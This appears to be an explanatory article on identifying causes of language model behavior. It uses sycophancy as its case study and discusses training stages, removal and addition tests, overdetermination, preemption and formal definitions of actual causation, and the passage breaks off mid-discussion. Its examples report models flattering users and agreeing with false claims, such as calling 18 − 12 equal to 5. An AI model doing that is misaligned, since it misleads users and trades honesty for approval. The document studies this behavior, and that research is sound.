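# Multiple and Overdetermined Causes of Language Model Behavior

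## What can cause a language model's behavior, and how causes are tested

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one. These probabilities depend on several rounds of training on different data and on the text that the operator and user supply. A model's behavior, meaning the kind of reply it tends to give, can therefore have several causes at once. If the other causes are enough to produce the behavior, removing one changes little, and anyone who judges by that change alone will wrongly conclude that the removed cause played no part.

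Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, shows why the cause of a reply can be hard to identify. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user says they believe 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. The model calls the user brilliant and answers 5. Suppose the same model answers 6 when the user asks the question without offering a guess. The pretraining text may contain many exchanges in which people agree with whoever spoke last. The sample replies used to train the model to act as an assistant may have been full of praise. The people who compared its replies during training may have preferred agreeable ones, or the reward model, a second model that imitates their judgments, may score compliments highly for some reason that no human rater shares. The company that runs the service may have put "be warm and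 encouraging" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. The user also stated a belief instead of only asking a question. Any of these could have caused the reply, and it would look the same in each case.

### The stages of training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes three training stages that most current models go through. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of mostly unstructured text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example prompts with the desired replies, some written by people and some by other models. The third stage, preference training, uses judgments of which of two replies is better. Developers can fit a reward model to those judgments and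 train the language model to produce high-scoring replies more often, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They can also train on the pairs directly, as in direct preference optimization (DPO).

Some developers add further stages, such as reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. The reward can also combine many signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an overly agreeable update of GPT-4o, lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply among the considerations behind these signals.

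The mathematics of RLHF is short. In the version that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze, the reward model assigns a score r(x, y) to reply y on prompt x, and developers choose the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring y to y′ comes out as σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)). Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training the language model against those scores leads, in the ideal case, to

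π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)),

where π₀ is the model before this stage, π the model after it, and β the strength of the optimization. Preference training in this picture reweights replies that the model could already give. If the earlier model never agrees with a false claim, no reward for agreement can make it start.

### What sycophancy covers

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for at least three behaviors. Deference is moving toward an answer or opinion that the user or another source has stated. Capitulation is abandoning an answer already given when the user objects. Flattery is exaggerated praise of the user. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measures deference by placing a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question, and capitulation by replying to a correct answer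 with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The subtraction example contains both flattery and deference.

Different kinds of sycophancy need not share a cause. For each of several behaviors, Vennemeyer and colleagues computed the average difference in a network's internal activity between examples that show the behavior and examples that do not. When they added the difference for wrongful agreement to a running model's activity, the model agreed wrongly more often, but its rate of praise barely changed. Adding the difference for praise made the model praise more often, with little effect on wrongful agreement. A factor that explains a model's compliments may therefore be unrelated to its wrong answers, so anyone making a claim about "the cause of sycophancy" needs to specify which behavior they mean.

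A model that changes its answer after a user's remark is not always being sycophantic. As Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) point out in *BASIL*, the remark can be valid evidence, in which case the change may be a rational update. Vennemeyer and colleagues count only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, which rules out ignorance. But this does not show how much weight a reasonable respondent should give to a confident user, and some of what the benchmarks record as deference may be rational updating.

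### Causes in a chain and causes side by side

In RLHF, preference judgments affect the language model only through the reward model. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had a language model label the features of paired replies, then used those features to predict which reply human raters had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors, and they concluded that sycophancy is "likely due in part" to the preference data. Shapira and colleagues trace how raters' preference for agreement leads to a higher reward for agreement, and how optimizing that reward makes the language model agree more.

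The data and the reward model are then two points on one causal path to the behavior. Developers could collect less biased judgments, or they could subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, as Shapira and colleagues propose. Either step would block the same influence, so identifying the judgments as a cause does not rule out the reward model as a cause. But if the reward model overvalues compliments although the raters did not, that influence begins at the reward model and competes with the raters' bias as an explanation.

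Training and the system prompt can each cause a behavior without the other. A model trained to lean toward agreement needs no instruction to agree, and an instruction to agree can work on a model without that leaning, so it makes sense to ask which of the two did more. The user's wording is another separate cause. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable yes/no questions and turned each into matched assertions, then gave all 440 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models showed almost no sycophancy when asked questions but much more when given assertions of the same content, and the scores rose as the user's phrasing went from a plain statement to a belief to a conviction. The models were not retrained between prompts, so the wording had an effect of its own.

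Causal chains can also run from one model to another. Yang and colleagues note that frontier models, which had themselves been through preference training, generated a sizable share of the SFT data in the open training recipes they studied. Human preferences for agreement may therefore reach a model through its SFT data. In a comparison of training stages, that influence would appear as an effect of SFT.

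### Removal tests and addition tests

In a removal test, researchers remove one candidate cause, leave the others in place, and check whether the behavior changes. They can delete a line of the system prompt and rerun the same questions, or retrain the model without a body of data. They can also ablate a component of the network by replacing its activity with zero, with its average value, or with a value recorded on another input. All three procedures rely on the but-for test, the rule that a factor is a cause only if the effect would not have occurred without it.

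An addition test adds one candidate cause to a model that lacks both it and its rivals, then checks whether the behavior appears. Clean tests are rare because any usable assistant has already been through pretraining and usually further training. In a typical example, *Sweet Talkers* (2026) describes a finding that models trained to be warm and empathic are more sycophantic, but those models may already have tended to agree with users before the warmth training.

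Reducing a behavior by adding a remedy does not show what caused it. For example, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, fine-tuned models on synthetic examples in which a statement's truth was unrelated to the user's opinion, and sycophancy fell. Instructing a model not to be sycophantic does not identify the cause either, and it is an unreliable remedy. In the experiments of *SWAY* (2026), its effect varied widely between models, and in some it left sycophancy unchanged or made it worse. Dubois and colleagues compared such an instruction with removing the user's assertion, which they did by having a model first recast it as a question. On their statistical scale, where lower means less sycophantic, untreated assertions scored 1.13, and the instruction lowered this to 0.51. Recasting lowered it to 0.16 when the answering model did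 it and to −0.55 when a separate model did.

What each test can detect depends on how the causes combine. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a component C that receives input from A and B. If C needs both inputs, disrupting either one breaks the behavior, while restoring only one in a disrupted network has no effect. If C needs just one, disrupting A alone has no effect because B still suffices, but restoring A alone brings the behavior back. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states the general result, which *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) repeats. Disrupting components finds every part of an AND structure but misses parts of an OR structure, and restoring them does the reverse. Both methods find inputs whose effects add up.

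Nothing in this logic is special to network components, so it extends to prompts and training data. With preemption included, where one cause produces the effect and a second that would have been enough stays idle because of the first, the outcomes are these:

| How the factor relates to the behavior | Remove it, leave the rest | Add it, rivals absent |
|---|---|---|
| No influence | No change | Nothing appears |
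| Single cause | Behavior stops | Behavior appears |
| Additive cause (supplies a share) | Behavior weakens | Weaker behavior appears |
| Joint cause (works only with another) | Behavior stops | Nothing appears |
| Overdetermination (another active cause is also enough) | **No change** | Behavior appears |
| Preemption, the cause that did the work | **No change**: the idle cause takes over | Behavior appears |
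| Preemption, the idle cause | No change | Behavior appears |

A removal test that finds no change in behavior cannot rule out the removed factor as a cause. This result is expected if the factor is irrelevant, but it is equally expected if the factor is one of two overdetermining causes, each sufficient by itself, or if the factor alone produced the behavior but a backup cause would have produced it otherwise. An addition test would detect the factor in the last two cases, but it can miss causes that produce the behavior only in combination.

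Running both tests on one factor at a time can still miss a cause. Suppose A and B produce the behavior together, and C produces it alone. Removing A changes nothing because C remains, and adding A alone does nothing because B is missing. A therefore fails both tests, even though it can affect the behavior when C is absent. The two tests also can't distinguish overdetermination from preemption, because that requires evidence about which cause was active at the time. Interpretability researchers have such evidence for some "backup heads", components that do little until another component fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 0.7 of the lost effect, so a removal test would have shown only about 0.3 of the original component's effect.

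Underestimates of this sort arise even without backups, because a rate cannot exceed 100%. The formula of Shapira and colleagues implies that preference training adds a term that depends on the reward to the log-odds of agreement (the logarithm of the probability of agreeing divided by the probability of not agreeing). In an invented example, a neutral model agrees with a false claim half the time, an agreeable tendency from earlier training multiplies the odds by nine, and so does the reward. Either factor alone raises the rate from 50% to 90%, and both together raise it to 98.8% (odds of 81 to 1). Adding one factor to the neutral model therefore raises the rate by 40 percentage points, while removing one when both are present lowers it by only about nine, although each factor's strength is the same in both tests.

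### The cause of one reply and the cause of a rate

"Why did the model tell this user that 18 − 12 is 5?" is a question about an actual cause, the cause of one particular event, whereas "Why does the model agree with false claims so often?" is about a general tendency. Shapira and colleagues define a model's sycophancy as a general tendency, its expected agreement over a distribution of prompts that convey a false belief and over the replies it might generate to each. Most experiments measure tendencies like this, and their results do not directly establish what caused a single reply.

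Yao and colleagues compare two quantities for multiple-choice questions, the lead and the push. The lead is the log-odds of the model's own answer against the option the user names. The push is how much the user's remark shrinks that lead. The answer can move to the named option only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Within any one model, the push of "I think the answer is X" differed by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers, while the lead was several times larger for firmly held ones. Whether an answer flipped therefore depended mostly on how firmly the model had held it.

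Suppose a question has two options, and two cues, such as a line in the system prompt and a remark by the user, each push the model 3 units toward the wrong one, with their effects adding up. If the right answer starts with a lead of 2 units, either cue is enough to change the model's answer, so the wrong answer is overdetermined. If the lead is 4, both cues are needed, and they are joint causes. If the lead is 7, the model keeps its answer despite both cues. The rate of wrong answers averages over questions with different leads, so an experiment that finds a moderate effect of the system prompt line on that rate may be mixing replies for which the line was necessary with replies for which it was superfluous.

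*SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) measures the two levels separately. It gave nine open models the same personal situations in eight versions, including a neutral one, a confident one, one that asks for validation, one with emotional pressure and one with an instruction to judge independently. It reports the rate of sycophantic replies under the neutral version and, for each situation, the share of the 28 pairs of versions in which one reply was sycophantic and the other was not. This share is zero both when all eight replies are sycophantic and when none are. On open-ended requests for advice, the models tended to affirm the user in most versions, whereas on statements with a built-in assumption, several models changed their verdict with the framing. When every version draws a sycophantic reply, the reply stays sycophantic after the request for validation is removed. The request may have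 had no influence, or it may have been one of two sufficient causes, along with a tendency the model acquired in training.

Causes are also hard to identify because a model can, by chance, answer the same prompt differently each time. If a line in the system prompt raises the rate of sycophantic replies from 60% to 90%, and never turns a sycophantic reply into a corrective one, then about 60 of every 90 sycophantic replies would have been sycophantic without that line, but we can't tell which ones from the rates alone.

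## When a factor counts as a cause although removing it changes nothing

The but-for test dates back at least to 1748, when David Hume defined causes by what would be missing without them. David Lewis gave the idea its best-known modern form in 1973. As Halpern and Pearl explain in *Causes and Explanations* (2008), Lewis counted C as a cause of E if a chain of events leads from C to E and each event in the chain would not have occurred without the one before it.

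Lewis's account gives the wrong result when two vandals throw rocks that hit a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. If one vandal had stayed at home, or one rock had missed, the other rock would still have broken the window, so no chain of dependence leads from either throw to the broken glass. The account therefore implies that neither throw is a cause, even though nothing else broke the window.

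With three factors the problem gets worse, because each factor can fail both the removal test and the addition test. Suppose a user states a false claim, and correcting the user starts just under 4 units of log-odds ahead of agreeing. Three factors each push the model 2 units toward agreeing, namely the user's confident wording (A), a line in the system prompt (B) and a habit from the fine-tuning data (C). If the model always gives the more probable answer, it agrees whenever the pushes add up to 4 or more. All three together add up to 6. Removing any one leaves 4, so the model still agrees. Any one alone supplies only 2, so the model corrects the user. Removing any two of the three would have stopped the agreement.

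This is not strictly overdetermination, because none of the three factors would have been enough alone. They aren't joint causes either, because the model would have behaved the same if any one of them had been removed. The closest case in *Overdetermining Causes* (Schaffer, 2003) is a roof that rests on ten columns when any five would hold it up.

### Sufficient sets of conditions

Some philosophers define a cause as something sufficient for the effect, rather than something the effect depends on. In the simplest version, a cause is any event that guarantees the effect, given the laws of nature. This definition works for the rocks but not for the three factors, because none of them guarantees agreement.

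In 1965, John Mackie proposed looking at the parts of sufficient conditions. An INUS condition is an insufficient but non-redundant part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. The user's wording (A) fits this description. A and the prompt line (B) are sufficient together, but neither is sufficient alone. The pair is unnecessary because B and C together would also have produced the effect.

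For a factor to be a cause on a particular occasion, Mackie required it to be at least an INUS condition and, as Schaffer reports, to belong to every minimally sufficient condition (one with no part to spare) that actually occurred. B and C form such a condition without A, so A is redundant and does not count as a cause. The same reasoning rules out B, C and each of the two rocks.

Richard Wright, a legal scholar, was writing about liability, where a court can't conclude that nobody broke the window. Under his 1985 NESS test, a factor is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that were present. A is a cause because it is a necessary element of the set {A, B}, and B and C are causes for the same reason. Each rock is also a cause. Wright required a factor to belong to at least one minimally sufficient set that occurred, whereas Mackie required it to belong to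 every such set, so A, B and C are all causes under Wright's test but not under Mackie's.

### Causes individually or only together

Schaffer calls the two positions individualism and collectivism. Individualists hold that each rock throw is a cause of the shattering, while collectivists hold that only the two throws together are. Mackie and Lewis both settled on collectivism, though they found the intuitions unclear and decided on theoretical grounds.

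One of Schaffer's arguments for individualism is that we can use each throw as we use other causes. Anyone who knows about the first throw can predict that the window will break and explain why it did, and a judge would not excuse the first vandal because there was a second. The philosopher D. H. Mellor objected that an overdetermining factor does not raise the probability of the effect, since the other factor has already made it certain. Schaffer replies that ordinary causes do not always raise the probability of their effects either. A vandal with a weak arm may throw first and so keep a stronger but timid vandal from throwing. This lowers the chance that the window will break, but if it does break, the weak vandal's throw is still the cause.

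Schaffer also points out that an unbroken physical process runs from each throw to the window. Collectivists can answer that effects normally depend on their causes, and the window's breaking doesn't depend on either throw alone. But dependence is also missing in preemption, where nearly everyone agrees that the rock that arrived first is a cause, so it is a poor guide when there is a second sufficient factor. Collectivists also have to explain what one rock does by itself. If it does nothing, it is unclear how two such rocks break a window. If it contributes part of the force, and that part would have been enough, it is hard to see why it isn't a cause. Schaffer thinks collectivist intuitions come from how the case is described, since people tend to think of nine causes when they hear about "nine riflemen" but only one when they hear about "one firing squad".

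Only some of this carries over to the three factors. The case for counting each one as a cause is that it supplies 2 of the 6 units, and the total could not be 6 if each contributed nothing. But knowing that the line is in the system prompt is not enough to predict agreement, because the line alone is too weak to produce it. An individualist also cannot say that each contribution would have been enough by itself.

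Martin Bunzl argued in 1979 that overdetermination never really happens, because with one rock fewer, the window would have shattered slightly differently, and that would have been a different event. Schaffer objects that by this standard a hound baying in the distance is a cause of a murder, since the sound very slightly changes how the murder happens. Bunzl's idea is still useful for studying language models. Removing A leaves the model's answer unchanged but lowers the total push from 6 to 4, so a researcher who records log-odds instead of answers will detect all three factors with ordinary removal tests. Schaffer's objection still applies, because the same measurement will also detect every stray word that moves the log-odds by a hundredth.

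### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Computer scientists instead kept the idea that an effect depends on its cause, but allowed that dependence to hold under a contingency, in which we suppose that other factors are changed or held fixed. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl state this with structural equations, which give the value of each variable in terms of others. For the three factors, let A, B and C be 1 if present and 0 if absent. The model agrees (Y = 1) if 2A + 2B + 2C ≥ 4. To find what would have happened without A, we set A to 0, regardless of what normally determines it, and recompute Y.

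Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, sets out three versions: the original of 2001, an update of 2005 and his own modification. In all of them, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ, where X can be one variable or several, if three conditions hold:

- AC1: X = x and φ both actually occurred.
- AC2: φ depends on X under a permitted contingency.
- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

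Without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause of it.

The versions differ in the contingencies that AC2 permits. The original divides the other variables into two groups, W and the rest. AC2(a) requires that φ not occur for some alternative value x′ of X and some setting w of the variables in W, which need not match what actually happened. AC2(b) restricts the choice of w by requiring that φ occur when X has its actual value and W stays at w, no matter which of the remaining variables, if any, we reset to their actual values.

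This guard turned out to be too weak. *Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a case in which one man loads another's gun, the second man never fires, and a third man shoots the prisoner with his own gun. The original definition counts the loader as a cause of the death, because the death would depend on the loading if the second man fired and the third did not. The updated definition avoids this result by requiring φ to occur even when only some of the variables in W take their supposed values. If the third man does not shoot and the second still does not fire, the prisoner lives whether or not the gun is loaded, so the loader is no longer a cause.

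Halpern's modification is simpler. A contingency may hold other variables fixed, but only at the values they actually had. In symbols, AC2 requires

[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, where w is the actual value of W,

which means that φ fails when we set X to x′ and hold W where it was. No counterpart to AC2(b) is then necessary. According to BSPS's *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's 2016 book, he presents this version as his best.

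The original definition lets us suppose that the fine-tuned habit (C) is absent. The pushes then add up to 4 with the user's wording (A) and 2 without it, so the agreement depends on A, and A is a cause. The updated definition gives the same result, since bringing C back only strengthens the push. By symmetry, B and C are causes too.

Under the modified definition, we can hold B and C only at their actual value, which is present. The total is then at least 4 whatever we do to A, so A alone is not a cause. But if we remove A and B together, the total falls to 2 and the agreement stops. Removing just one of them would not have stopped it, so the pair is minimal and counts as a cause. The pairs {A, C} and {B, C} qualify in the same way, so each factor is part of two causes. In the two-rock case, the only cause is the pair of throws.

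| Definition | One of the two rocks | One of the three factors |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test, Lewis's chains | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Sufficient alone, given the laws | Cause | Not a cause |
| Mackie's 1965 condition | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Wright's NESS test | Cause | Cause |
| Halpern-Pearl, original and updated | Cause | Cause |
| Halpern-Pearl, modified | Part of one cause | Part of two causes |

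The definitions differ less than they appear to in the table. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in his sense, and he proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the two older ones.

Each version also corresponds to an experiment. For the original, researchers would first remove the fine-tuned habit and then run a removal test on the user's wording. For the modified version, they would remove factors in pairs. Either experiment would find all three factors in this example, whereas removing one factor at a time would find none. However, the number of removals to test grows quickly with the number of candidate causes. Ten candidates make 45 pairs and 1,023 possible groups.

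### Preemption

In the standard example of preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Under the but-for test, Suzy's throw doesn't count as a cause, because the bottle would have broken anyway. An equation that includes only the two throws can't be used to distinguish Suzy's from Billy's either, because both have the same role in it.

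Halpern and Pearl therefore add variables for whether each rock hits. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's hits if he throws and Suzy's has not already hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. Billy's rock did not in fact hit, and the modified definition lets us hold that fact fixed while supposing that Suzy did not throw. Then neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause under the same test. If we take away his throw and hold any of the other variables at their actual values, the bottle still shatters, because Suzy's rock hits it.

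Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, apply the same reasoning to an imaginary bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else without checking. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. It would also have rejected a man with her credit or a woman with good credit, so neither her gender nher credit passes the but-for test. But Alice never failed a credit check, because the bank never ran one. If we hold fixed that she did not fail a check and suppose that she was a man, she gets the loan, so her gender caused the rejection and her bad credit was a backup cause that had no effect.

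In a preemption version of the three-factor example, the fine-tuned habit becomes active only when at least one of the other two factors, the user's wording and the prompt line, is missing. When all three factors are present, the wording and the prompt line supply 4 units and the habit stays inactive. Removing either of those two activates the habit, which restores the total to 4. Removing the habit changes nothing. But if we hold the habit inactive, as it actually was, and remove the user's wording, the total falls to 2 and the model corrects the user. Under the modified definition, the wording and the prompt line are each a cause on their own, and the habit is neither a cause nor part of one.

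Here too, researchers can't tell which factor was idle by removing and adding factors, even if they record log-odds, because any one factor gives 2 units and any two or all three give 4. They would need evidence from inside the model that the habit was idle and a way to hold it idle, for example by freezing a backup component's activity at the recorded value while ablating the main one.

### Conflicting definitions and identical equations

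The modified definition handles Suzy and Billy but gives an odd result for a switch. Suppose a switch sends current through one of two circuits, and a lamp lights if either circuit carries current. Most people would say the switch's position did not cause the lamp to light, because the lamp would have lit in either position. But if we again hold the actual facts fixed, so that the unused circuit still carries no current when we flip the switch, the lamp goes out. The modified definition therefore counts the switch's position as a cause. A chatbot service has such a switch if it routes each user to one of two models that both agree with false claims.

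Lee and Bareinboim compare how earlier definitions handle the two cases. A 2018 definition by Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens correctly excludes the switch but also excludes Suzy's throw. Beckers's later definition, which builds on the NESS test, includes both, as do all the Halpern-Pearl versions.

Their own definition sets three conditions. First, the outcome must depend on the factor under some contingency, meaning a supposed change to other variables. The contingency may change only variables that would stay the same if the factor were different, and every change must be necessary. Second, each intermediate step on some path from the factor to the outcome must itself be a cause. Third, the alternative to the factor must not meet the first two conditions in the situation where it replaces the factor. The switch is not a cause under this definition because flipping it changes both circuits,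 so a contingency cannot alter either one, and the lamp stays lit. Suzy's throw is a cause because Billy's decision to throw does not depend on hers, so we can suppose that he does not throw. Each of the three factors in the original sycophancy example is also a cause on its own, since we can, for example, suppose the habit absent when testing the wording.

Lee and Bareinboim say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first definition based on structural equations alone to classify all the standard cases correctly, meaning in line with common intuitions. A close variant of the Suzy example needs extra treatment. If Billy sees Suzy throw and therefore keeps his own rock, their basic definition classifies her throw as a switch and does not count it as a cause of the shattering. To get the expected answer, they either record whose rock broke the bottle as part of the outcome or treat Billy's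 decision as independent of Suzy's throw. So far, the definition covers only single factors, not groups.

No definition can avoid this difficulty entirely. Preemption can be described with just two variables, Suzy's throw and Billy's, where Billy's rock counts only if Suzy does not throw. Since Billy does throw, the equation reduces to "the bottle shatters if Suzy throws or if she doesn't", which is also the equation for the switch. Anyone who uses only that equation has to give both cases the same verdict. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, found the same pattern in a series of published counterexamples. Each description fits two stories that people judge differently, and adding variables distinguishes them. The two versions of the three-factor example are such a pair, since the model agrees under the same combinations of factors in both. Halpern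 and Pearl accept this, and think people who disagree about a cause should argue about which model better represents the situation. But Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that equations alone are not enough, and added a theory of what is normal.

Whether a factor counts as a cause can also depend on which alternatives the causal model includes. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison while Julie gives him a full one. Jane is a cause of his death under the two older Halpern-Pearl definitions. She is not a cause under the NESS test, because any sufficient set that includes Julie's dose remains sufficient without Jane's. She is not a cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition either, but she becomes part of one if the model's only alternative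 for Julie is giving half a dose. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's status should depend on what Julie might have done instead.

The same thing can happen when researchers test a prompt. Suppose a line in the system prompt pushes the model 4 units toward agreeing and the user's wording adds 2. If researchers consider only replacing the line with a milder one worth 2 units, the wording is part of a cause under the modified definition. If they also consider deleting the line, the wording is no longer part of a cause, because deleting the line alone stops the agreement.

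### Replies drawn at random

So far the model has always given its more probable answer, but deployed models usually draw their replies at random. With a starting lead of 4 units against agreement, a model that samples in proportion to its probabilities agrees 88% of the time when all three factors are present, 50% with two, 12% with one, and about 2% with none. Removing any one factor from the full set now lowers the rate of agreement by 38 percentage points, which an ordinary removal test can detect over many replies.

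Sampling makes it harder to identify the causes of a single reply. Suppose all three factors were present and the model agreed. Would it have agreed if the user had been less confident? In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers defends what he calls the simple semantics, under which the replies the model might have given are those it produces when run on the changed prompt, regardless of the reply it actually gave. In this example, the probability that it would have agreed is 50%.

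Other researchers hold the randomness fixed. Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues, both in 2025, assumed that the random numbers behind the actual reply would also have been behind the alternative one, and used the Gumbel-max trick, a sampling method that makes this possible. The actual reply is then evidence about the alternative, because a model that agreed probably drew numbers that made agreement likely. With two possible answers, their assumption implies a 57% chance (0.50 divided by 0.88) that the model would have agreed anyway. Other ways of linking the two draws fit the same agreement rates and give figures as low as 43%. Beckers gives an example in which two ways of linking the draws match the same observable probabilities, but the chance of a different output is 0 under one and 1 under the other.

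Beckers's main argument is that when users and developers talk about a language model, they mean its probabilities, whatever machinery draws from them. Computers generate pseudo-random numbers from a starting value, which might be the time of day. If that machinery counted as part of the model, the answer to "what would the model have said to a different prompt?" could depend on when the model was run. Every token the model generates depends on the whole prompt, so once the prompt changes, each draw is a new one. He allows that fixing the randomness is useful for some purposes, such as comparing models with fewer samples. But it favors alternative replies close to the actual one, so it is poorly suited to explaining a reply, which involves finding small changes to the prompt that would have led to a clearly different one.

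If Beckers is right, we can give only a probability that this particular reply would have come anyway, and that probability is the same for every reply to that prompt. AC2 requires a yes or a no, so it can't be applied to a sampled reply as it stands. Beckers's result also covers only changes to the prompt, and he leaves changes to the model's parameters for later work. The result therefore applies to the user's wording and the system prompt line but not to the fine-tuned habit.

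Urbaniak and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score called probabilistic causal impact. It combines whether the outcome would have persisted with the candidate cause left as it was and whether the outcome would have changed if the candidate had been different. Halpern's definition depends on whether any suitable contingency exists, while the score averages over many contingencies, weighted by a distribution that the analyst chooses. It can be estimated by random sampling. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. On a synthetic model that included overdetermination and preemption, the score matched the established verdicts in all ten checks.

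Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can hide a dependence that only a few rare contingencies reveal, and that sampling can miss those contingencies altogether. The method also needs a fitted causal model that can simulate what would have happened. To use it on a sycophantic reply, researchers would have to know how the training data, the prompt and the user's wording combine, but several mechanisms can fit the same observations equally well.

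## Choosing "the" cause and dividing responsibility among several

The Halpern-Pearl definitions and their rivals sort factors into causes and non-causes, but they do not rank the causes. People who explain a model's behavior usually want a ranking. For example, they name one factor as the cause of a model's sycophancy, or attribute 70% of it to the reward model. Psychologists and philosophers call the step from "a cause" to "the cause" causal selection.

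Many philosophers have doubted that any principle governs the choice of one cause among several. As Hitchcock and Knobe recount in *Cause and Norm* (2009), John Stuart Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and that nobody has a right to reserve the name for one of them. David Lewis called the practice "invidious discrimination" and declined to discuss it. Hitchcock and Knobe think the practice is useful because it tends to pick out good targets for intervention. A student who failed a test would have avoided the bad grade if she had drunk less the night before, or if a lion had eaten her teacher. Both claims may be true, but only the drinking is worth thinking about before the next test.

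### Abnormal conditions

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959), proposed that people reserve the word "cause" for deliberate human acts and for conditions that depart from the normal course of events. Oxygen is normally present in a house, so it is a mere condition of a house fire, but if oxygen leaked into a laboratory that keeps it out and a fire followed, the leak would be the cause. What counts as normal also depends on who is asking. In their example of a famine in India, a peasant may blame the drought, while an international food agency treats drought as normal and blames the government for not building up reserves.

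Almost every language model is pretrained on human text, so people tend to overlook pretraining when they explain a model's behavior, as they overlook oxygen when they explain a fire. They name a line in the system prompt or an unusual reward instead, though the behavior may depend just as much on the pretraining.

"Normal" can mean usual or permitted. Knobe and Fraser (2008) told people about a philosophy department where administrative assistants may take pens from the receptionist's desk and professors may not, although both regularly do. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist needs one and has none left. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's average agreement that the professor caused the problem was 5.2, against 2.8 for the assistant, even though the problem depended equally on both.

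A natural suspicion is that people simply blame rule-breakers. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, tested a case where that suspicion and their own theory give opposite predictions. Participants read stories such as one in which Billy and Suzy enter a room with a motion detector. In some versions, the detector goes off only if two people are present, and in others one person is enough. Billy was either supposed to be there or not. Among the 426 people whose answers they analyzed, average agreement that Billy caused the outcome came out as follows, again on a scale from 1 to 7:

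| | Billy follows the rule | Billy breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both people needed | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| Either person enough | 4.18 | 3.25 |

When either person's action was enough, people rated Billy as less of a cause if he broke the rule. A second experiment with 370 people replaced forbidden acts with unlikely events and found the same reversal. Ratings rose from 4.58 to 5.58 when both events were needed and fell from 4.67 to 3.89 when either was enough. A simple bias toward blaming rule-breakers cannot explain why the ratings fell.

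Icard and colleagues explain the reversal with a formula. When people judge a cause, they imagine alternatives, and they imagine normal events more readily than abnormal ones. Let p be the chance that someone imagines the factor as present. The factor's causal strength is then

(1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency.

Necessity is 1 if the outcome would have failed without the factor and 0 otherwise. Sufficiency is the chance that the factor brings about the outcome when the other factors vary. If either of two factors is enough, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1, so the strength is p, which falls as the factor becomes more abnormal. If both are needed, necessity is 1 and sufficiency is q, the chance of imagining the other factor as present. The strength is then 1 − p(1 − q), which rises as the factor becomes more abnormal. With q at 0.5, lowering p from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the strength from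 0.55 to 0.95. Knobe and Icard later confirmed two further predictions with 1,008 participants. One was that breaking a norm raises an agent's rating more if the other agent also breaks one.

Researchers still disagree about the role of norms. *Two types of typicality* reports a series of studies based on the pen story and concludes that the prevailing view of how statistical norms affect these judgments is "badly mistaken". It favors the view that when people say in everyday speech what caused an outcome, they are partly assigning responsibility for it.

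### When more causes are present than the outcome needs

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, propose instead that people imagine alternatives that are both likely and close to what happened, then pick the factor whose presence correlates best with the outcome across those alternatives. In one of their experiments, any two of three factors are enough, as in the three-factor example. A player draws one ball from each of three urns and wins if at least two are colored. The chance of a colored ball is 5% in one urn, 50% in another and 95% in the last. The player draws a colored ball from all three.

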